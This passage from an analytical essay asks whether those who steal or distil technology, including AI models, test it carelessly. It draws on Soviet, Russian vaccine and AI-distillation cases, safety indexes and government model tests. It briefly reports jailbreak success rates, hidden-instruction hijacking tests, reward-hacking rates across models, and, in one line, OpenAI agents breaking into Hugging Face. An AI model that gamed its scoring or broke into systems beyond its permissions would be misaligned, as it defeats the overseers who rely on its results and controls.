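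Trials with 76 people can reveal common side effects but not rare ones. If nobody out of *n* people suffers a particular harm, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 76 people, that is almost 4 per cent. With 30,000 vaccinated people, it is 0.01 per cent. So when the Russian government was proposing to give the vaccine to healthy people in August 2020, it couldn't have ruled out a serious side effect in one person out of 30.

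The risk fell mostly, but not entirely, on the Russian public. Gamaleya's scientists said they had injected themselves before the trials began, and Putin said one of his daughters had taken the vaccine. If both claims are true, the scientists and Putin were either very tolerant of risk or sure that the vaccine was safe, and it would be hard to call them indifferent to who got hurt. The approval was at first for limited use, and Russia's mass vaccination campaign started only in December, after the developers had announced early results from the large trial.

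In February 2021 they published interim results showing 91.6 per cent efficacy against symptomatic Covid-19. *The Coming of Age of Nucleic Acid Vaccines during COVID-19* gives 70.4 per cent for AstraZeneca's vaccine and 66.9 per cent for Janssen's, though the trials took place in different countries and measured slightly different outcomes.

Critics questioned the data from both stages. *Recent Update of COVID-19 Vaccines* mentions concerns about apparently duplicated results in the paper on the small trials. The biologist Enrico Bucci and others later pointed out inconsistent numbers in the report on the large trial. The developers said these were typing errors and corrected them, but didn't release the full data that outsiders needed to check the results. *An Appraisal of the Current Scenario in Vaccine Research for COVID-19* also criticizes them for not publishing the trial's protocol,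 so readers couldn't compare what the researchers had planned to measure with what they reported. The European Medicines Agency began reviewing the vaccine but never approved it.

Even if the 91.6 per cent figure is right, it doesn't show that the early approval was careful. Suppose 80 per cent of vaccines with good results in small trials succeed in large ones. A government that always skipped the large trial would then look wise four times out of five. A thief that runs an AI model without testing it would also look wise if it had no accident.

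#### Other governments in a hurry

Russia wasn't the only country that approved a vaccine early.

| Vaccine | First approval in its home country | The large trial at that point | Whether Western governments had accused the country of targeting Covid research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik V (Russia) | August 2020 | Not yet started | Yes |
| Sinopharm's vaccine (China) | 2020, for emergency use | Under way | Yes |
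| Covaxin (India) | January 2021, for emergency use | Under way, with no efficacy results | No known accusation |
| AstraZeneca's vaccine (Britain) | December 2020, for emergency use | Interim results published | No known accusation |

Silicon UK's *Coronavirus* notes that in May 2020 American agencies warned that hackers linked to China were also trying to break into organisations doing Covid research. This casts doubt on a comparison sometimes drawn from China's emergency approval of the Sinopharm vaccine, which *COVID-19 vaccines* describes, that an honest country did what Russia did. The two countries under suspicion were the two that approved vaccines earliest, as the selection argument would predict.

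India weakens the pattern, because it approved Covaxin without efficacy results and nobody had accused it of hacking. Four countries are also far too few to separate the effect of hacking from that of their other differences. Russia and China have weaker independent regulators than Britain, and their leaders wanted the prestige of being first. Russia named its vaccine after Sputnik, the first satellite. Weak regulators and the desire for prestige could explain both the early approvals and the willingness to steal.

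In Russia's case, Putin may have been responsible for both the hacking and the vaccine's approval. He controls the intelligence services, and he announced the approval himself. The hackers and the vaccine's developers worked for different parts of the government, but neither group could refuse him, so his attitude to risk could have affected both. Whether it did is unknown, since no one has published evidence of what he was told about either.

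### What three famous cases can show

All three cases are well known for reasons related to danger. The Soviet bomb changed world politics, the airliner crashed in front of a crowd and a camera crew, and vaccines were under intense public scrutiny in 2020. If a state had stolen the design of a water pump, tested it properly and used it without trouble for 30 years, the case would have attracted little attention. Counting only famous cases will therefore probably exaggerate how often states that steal technology test it carelessly.

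The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because secrecy can hide harm. The Soviet government couldn't conceal a crash in Paris, but it kept the contamination of the Techa from the public for decades. We don't know how many other accidents it concealed.

Two of the cases are Soviet and one is Russian, and all three involve much the same intelligence services and a similar habit of announcing achievements on political dates, so they are closer to one example than to three. We can't infer from them how Israel, France or the United States would test stolen technology. Iran and Libya, which bought stolen centrifuge designs, make the sample somewhat more varied, but the evidence on them concerns how fast they moved more than how safely.

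We also know about the careful parts of the Soviet bomb project largely by luck. *The Khariton version*, by Khariton and Smirnov, points out that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, kept no historical record of its atomic project. Khariton publicly confirmed that the first bomb was a copy only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Before then, an outsider could have detected the explosion and suspected the theft, but could not have known how thoroughly KB-11 had checked the design. If a government stole an AI model today, the evidence that it had tested the model could stay secret for just as long.

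The cases still show that states that steal technology don't always neglect testing. The Soviets, for example, checked the American bomb design with great care. But a strong interest in avoiding failure doesn't guarantee good testing. The Tu-144 went into service unfinished even though every breakdown embarrassed the government that had ordered it.

To find out how *often* thieves are careless, researchers would need a list of thefts not chosen for being famous. The East German database is the best candidate. Researchers could draw a random sample of the stolen designs, trace them to the factories that used them, and compare the accidents there with those at similar factories that used East German designs. Many of the factories have closed, but some of their accident records may survive in the archives.

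## AI developers accused of copying others, and their safety records

In 2026, American companies and officials accused several Chinese developers of copying rivals' models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If willingness to copy goes with neglect of safety, the accused developers should have worse safety records than similar developers that don't copy. Their records are worse than those of the leading American companies, but it is less clear that copying is related to this, because the two groups also differ in country, funding, competitive position and how they release their models.

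### The accusations and China's reply

On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also says that MiniMax switched nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. If that is right, MiniMax was in a hurry, as we would expect from premise 1 of the selection argument.

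AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that in a memo of 23 April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to extract the abilities of American models. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes his claim that these campaigns let the copiers "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models".

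Anthropic made a weaker claim about safety, that models built by illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards. A company that trains its model on another model's answers to coding questions gets few examples of refusals, so the safeguards could be missing without anybody having removed them. This could happen even to a careful company that hadn't yet done its own safety training. Deliberate removal would be stronger evidence that a company is willing to cut safety corners. Anthropic's post includes no test results for the three companies' models, so it doesn't show whether their safeguards are missing or, if they are, why.

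On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said distillation was the core of these companies' AI development. They also thought the Chinese government probably knew. If the government knew and approved, the companies' own attitudes explain less of what they did.

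At least one detail in the agencies' account looks wrong. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies themselves date R1 to early 2025. The mistake may only be in the dates, but it is a reason not to treat every item on their list as established.

The accusers also have something to gain. Anthropic competes with these companies, and it argued in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. The day before Kratsios's memo, a US House committee advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions over the extraction of American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). These interests don't make the accusations false, and Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular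 DeepSeek researchers and that other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called them baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It also accused the United States of double standards, saying American companies' own reports show that they "extensively distill Chinese models". Nvidia, for example, has disclosed that it trained some of its models on outputs from DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models. But the two practices aren't equivalent, because the Chinese developers had released those models under licences that allow this, whereas Anthropic forbids it.

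A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) describes the American campaign as a new round of technology controls. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai didn't immediately respond to a reporter's questions about the September accusations, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

### Whether distillation is theft

In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary on the Institute for Law and AI's website, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that distillation isn't theft under American law. The distiller doesn't break into the developer's systems and never sees the weights or the source code. Copyright doesn't help the developer, because it protects a model's outputs only if a human contributed enough to them. Distilling a model doesn't in itself copy a patented method either.

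Developers have a better argument under trade-secret law, but Sokhansanj doubts it would succeed. A company has to make reasonable efforts to keep a trade secret, and anybody with an account can see a model's ordinary answers. A developer could reply that someone using thousands of coordinated accounts learns more than any normal customer would. An American appeals court once let a trade-secret claim proceed over the mass copying of insurance quotes from a website, but that case involved a private database and alleged copying of software code.

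Distillation often breaks the developer's terms of service, but Sokhansanj points out that if every such breach counted as theft, there would be no limit to what the word covers. The clearest legal risk comes from using false identities or getting around a ban, which could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking.

Even if distilling a rival's model is legal, it could still reveal a company's character, so legality alone doesn't rule out the comparison with weight theft. But the difficulty of an act and the likely penalty affect which companies are deterred. Distilling requires accounts and money to pay for the model's answers, and a company caught doing it usually loses the accounts. Stealing the weights is much harder and can lead to prison. Many cautious companies that would never attempt a break-in might be willing to distil.

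Suppose that 90 per cent of careless developers and 75 per cent of careful ones would distil a rival's model without permission, and that 30 per cent of careless developers and 10 per cent of careful ones would steal its weights. If an observer initially thought a developer equally likely to be careless or careful, learning that it had distilled a rival's model without permission would raise the probability that it was careless from 50 to 55 per cent. Learning instead that it had stolen weights would raise the probability to 75 per cent.

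On the same invented figures, a developer that refrained from distilling would have a 71 per cent chance of being careful. When nearly every developer breaks a rule, keeping it is stronger evidence about a developer than breaking it. But outsiders cannot tell which developers have refrained. The six companies that the agencies named are only those that somebody detected and chose to accuse. The agencies wrote that Chinese developers "including" these six were distilling, so there may be others.

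The scale of the copying and the deception involved also matter. Running thousands of accounts under false names is better evidence that a company would mislead a regulator than breaching a contract is. Sokhansanj suggests that the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek might be ordinary industry practice, which would make DeepSeek more like many American companies than like MiniMax. The agencies disagree. They accuse DeepSeek of an organised campaign against models from several companies, so Anthropic's count may cover only a small part of what DeepSeek did.

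Bad test results for a distilled model are a poor guide to how a stolen model would behave, even if distillers and weight thieves are equally willing to cut safety corners, because a stolen model starts with the original developer's safety training and a distilled one has only what the copier taught it. The results may still show how much safety training the copier chose to do.

### American companies that copied

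Semafor reports that Elon Musk, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, admitted that his company xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models. Sokhansanj quotes him as adding that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies", though Musk had an obvious reason to make xAI's conduct sound normal. His admission is stronger evidence of copying than an accusation from a competitor, and it provides an example of distillation by a company outside China.

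Several American developers have also taken books without permission. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books from online libraries. It could have paid for them, and it later bought and scanned millions of printed books. In June 2025 federal judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works.

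Court records in another case showed that Meta had downloaded books from similar libraries. A different judge ruled in Meta's favour on the training itself, because the authors suing it hadn't presented the right evidence of harm. Authors suing OpenAI make similar allegations.

Anthropic took other people's work because that was quicker or cheaper than getting it properly, which is close to what it accuses MiniMax of doing. Copying books is different from copying a competitor's product, though, and isn't evidence of how a company treats its rivals. A judge ruled against Anthropic over its pirated library, while no court has ruled on the Chinese companies' distillation. If a general disregard for other people's property led to careless testing, one would expect Anthropic to be among the more careless developers.

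### How the companies' safety practices compare

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. The index rates nine companies. Seven outside experts graded them in six areas, using evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June. Overall scores can range from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table sets these grades beside what is known or alleged about each company's copying. It lists Google DeepMind, which is based in London, under its American owner.

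| Group | Developer | Unauthorised copying | Overall grade and score | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accused Chinese companies | Z.ai | Alleged distillation | D− (0.88) | None |
| | Alibaba | Alleged distillation | D− (0.87) | None |
| | DeepSeek | Alleged distillation | F (0.47) | None |
| | Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun | Alleged distillation | Not rated | Not assessed |
| Chinese companies the agencies didn't name | Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent, Xiaomi | None alleged by the agencies | Not rated | Not assessed |
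| American companies | Anthropic | Pirated books | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| | OpenAI | Alleged use of pirated books | C (2.28) | Yes |
| | Google DeepMind | None established | C (2.01) | Yes |
| | Meta | Pirated books | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| | xAI | Distillation, admitted by Musk | F (0.65) | Yes |
| French company | Mistral | None established | F (0.33) | No full framework |

The three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the five American ones average 1.78. This difference, which appears to support the selection argument, comes almost entirely from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other three Western companies, Meta, xAI and Mistral, average 0.77. Like the Chinese companies, they generally trail the leaders in capability, so trailing in capability could explain the pattern about as well as copying does.

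Musk's admission allows a slightly better comparison among the companies that are behind. The four alleged or admitted distillers (Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI) average 0.72, while Meta and Mistral average just over 0.8. The difference is very small, but with so few companies it depends heavily on Mistral, which came last of all nine. Without Mistral, the comparison group is Meta alone, at 1.32, and the distillers look clearly worse.

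Anthropic's top grade counts against the view that taking other people's work is a reliable sign of neglecting safety. It doesn't refute the selection argument, which is only that thieves are disproportionately careless. The grade was also just a C+, and the grades are weak evidence of whether a company's models will stay under control. The institute gave OpenAI the second-highest score based on evidence collected a few weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

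#### The missing comparison within China

A comparison between accused and unaccused Chinese companies would be fairer, because they have the same regulators, customers and limits on buying American chips. The institute's index can't be used for this, because all three Chinese companies it rates are among the six the agencies named.

The institute says that the Chinese companies' grades largely reflect China's regulatory environment. Chinese developers must follow rules on political content but have been under less pressure to publish plans for extreme risks. Anthropic claims that DeepSeek used Claude to write politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid censored topics. If so, DeepSeek put effort into the kind of control its government enforces. An American company with the same attitude might have put that effort into something the institute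 rewards.

One Chinese developer that has not been accused of copying has done more on safety. In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, published a framework for managing frontier risks. This fits the selection argument, which predicts that developers not accused of copying will be more careful. But the laboratory is a state-backed research institute with less need to sell models, so it may have felt less pressure than Z.ai or Moonshot, and it is only one case.

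Researchers could make a much better comparison without any company's help. Tencent, Baidu and Xiaomi, which have not been accused, have all released open-weight models that a testing institute could download and run through the same tests as models from the six accused companies. If the unaccused companies' models did just as badly, country or open release would be a better explanation than copying. Some of the unaccused companies may have distilled other developers' models without anybody noticing, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should.

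#### How much the grades reward disclosure

The institute admits that it is hard to tell a company that does little safety work from one that publishes little about it. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the grades are based largely on public documents, plus a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Those five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) all ranked above the four that didn't answer.

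The institute's 37 indicators include whether a company filled in the survey and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could do thorough control testing in private and lose marks on both, although careful companies may be more willing to answer questions about safety. Z.ai's lead over Alibaba is only 0.01, so answering the survey could easily account for it.

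The index's "current harms" area depends less on what companies choose to publish. It includes models' results on safety tests run by outsiders, the companies' records of serious incidents and their military work. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C−, Meta and DeepSeek a D−, and xAI and Mistral an F. So two of the accused Chinese companies did better than every Western company outside the top three.

The accused companies did worse on "risk assessment", which covers whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and lets outsiders check the results. All three got an F, as did Mistral, while xAI got a D− and Meta a D+. This area is more relevant to the selection argument, but a company that runs such tests and keeps the results to itself would also get a low grade.

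Stanford and other universities publish a separate index that measures only how much developers disclose. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 out of 100 and xAI scored 14, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). DeepSeek and Meta scored poorly although they had released open-weight models. Anthropic and OpenAI ranked in the middle, so disclosure alone doesn't explain why they lead the Future of Life Institute's ranking.

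Published safety frameworks are similarly limited as evidence. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, and Mistral both promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one, but neither had published a full framework by June 2026. Only one of the two has been accused of distillation, so the broken promise doesn't distinguish accused companies from others. The American companies did publish frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute finds that these sometimes lack measurable limits and independent audits. It also says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models become too dangerous, in some cases because competitors might not pause.

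### What tests of the models found

Government testers have examined models from three of the accused companies. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When tested with publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, the DeepSeek models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other restricted tasks in 95 to 100 per cent of tests. The American models did so in 5 to 12 per cent, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The American models included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. If its results fell within that range, open release can't fully explain DeepSeek's results.

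Z.ai did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. When testers gave it ten practical tasks in building software exploits without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. The testers also tried hijacking attacks, which hide instructions in an email or document that the model reads. None of the publicly known attacks worked.

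The agencies accuse Z.ai of distilling billions of tokens from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If it did, and used them to train GLM-5.2, then Z.ai copied extensively and still produced a model that resists attacks fairly well. Some of that resistance might have come from the copied models, because a model trained on another's outputs can learn its refusals as well as its answers. Sokhansanj proposes that CAISI investigate whether distillation transfers safeguards or removes them. Until somebody does, Anthropic's claim that copies are unlikely to keep safeguards is a reasonable guess, though GLM-5.2 is a possible exception.

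UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Moonshot's newest model didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out simulated attacks. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The testers had switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure those models' full abilities, so the assessment doesn't show whose safeguards were better.

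Kimi K3 was much less capable at hacking than the best American models, despite its strong general performance. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain this. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacking computers, so a company that trained mostly on Claude's answers would have few examples of that work to learn from. If so, Anthropic's misuse safeguards also limited what Kimi K3 could do. They would not limit someone who stole Claude's weights, because the thief would get the hacking ability too.

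#### Other reasons for weak safeguards

CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with American models partly measures how the companies release their products. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but it tested the American models' safeguards with their developers' external filters switched on. It warns that results from Z.ai's own service might differ. The test fairly reflects the danger to other people, since anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters, but it is a worse guide to how much care Z.ai took with its own service.

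Weaker safeguards may also reflect a lag in development. CAISI estimates that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about eight months, and safeguards may have improved in that time. Testing Z.ai's latest model against an American model with similar abilities would help show whether carelessness or this lag explains the difference.

Most of these tests are about misuse safeguards. Tests of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task, are closer to control testing. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, recently compared how often many models do this. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the top seven places, and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8 per cent. Open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among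 the worst, but so were Nvidia's. The rate was 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Google DeepMind's result is hard to blame on copying or a lack of money. Gemini 3.8 Flash is one of its smaller, cheaper models, and its larger Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant of all to hidden instructions. A company can evidently take much more care with one model than another, or find one much harder to train well. An observer who tested only one model from an accused company could easily misjudge the company.

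Money may matter more for some of the others. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, which is little for a company that has to pay for both training and testing frontier models. A government that stole a model could afford far more testing. But xAI, Meta and Nvidia have much more money than Z.ai, and not all their models are safe. In Gray Swan's test of resistance to hidden instructions, the most vulnerable model was an open-weight one from Nvidia, which attackers compromised 94.3 per cent of the time.
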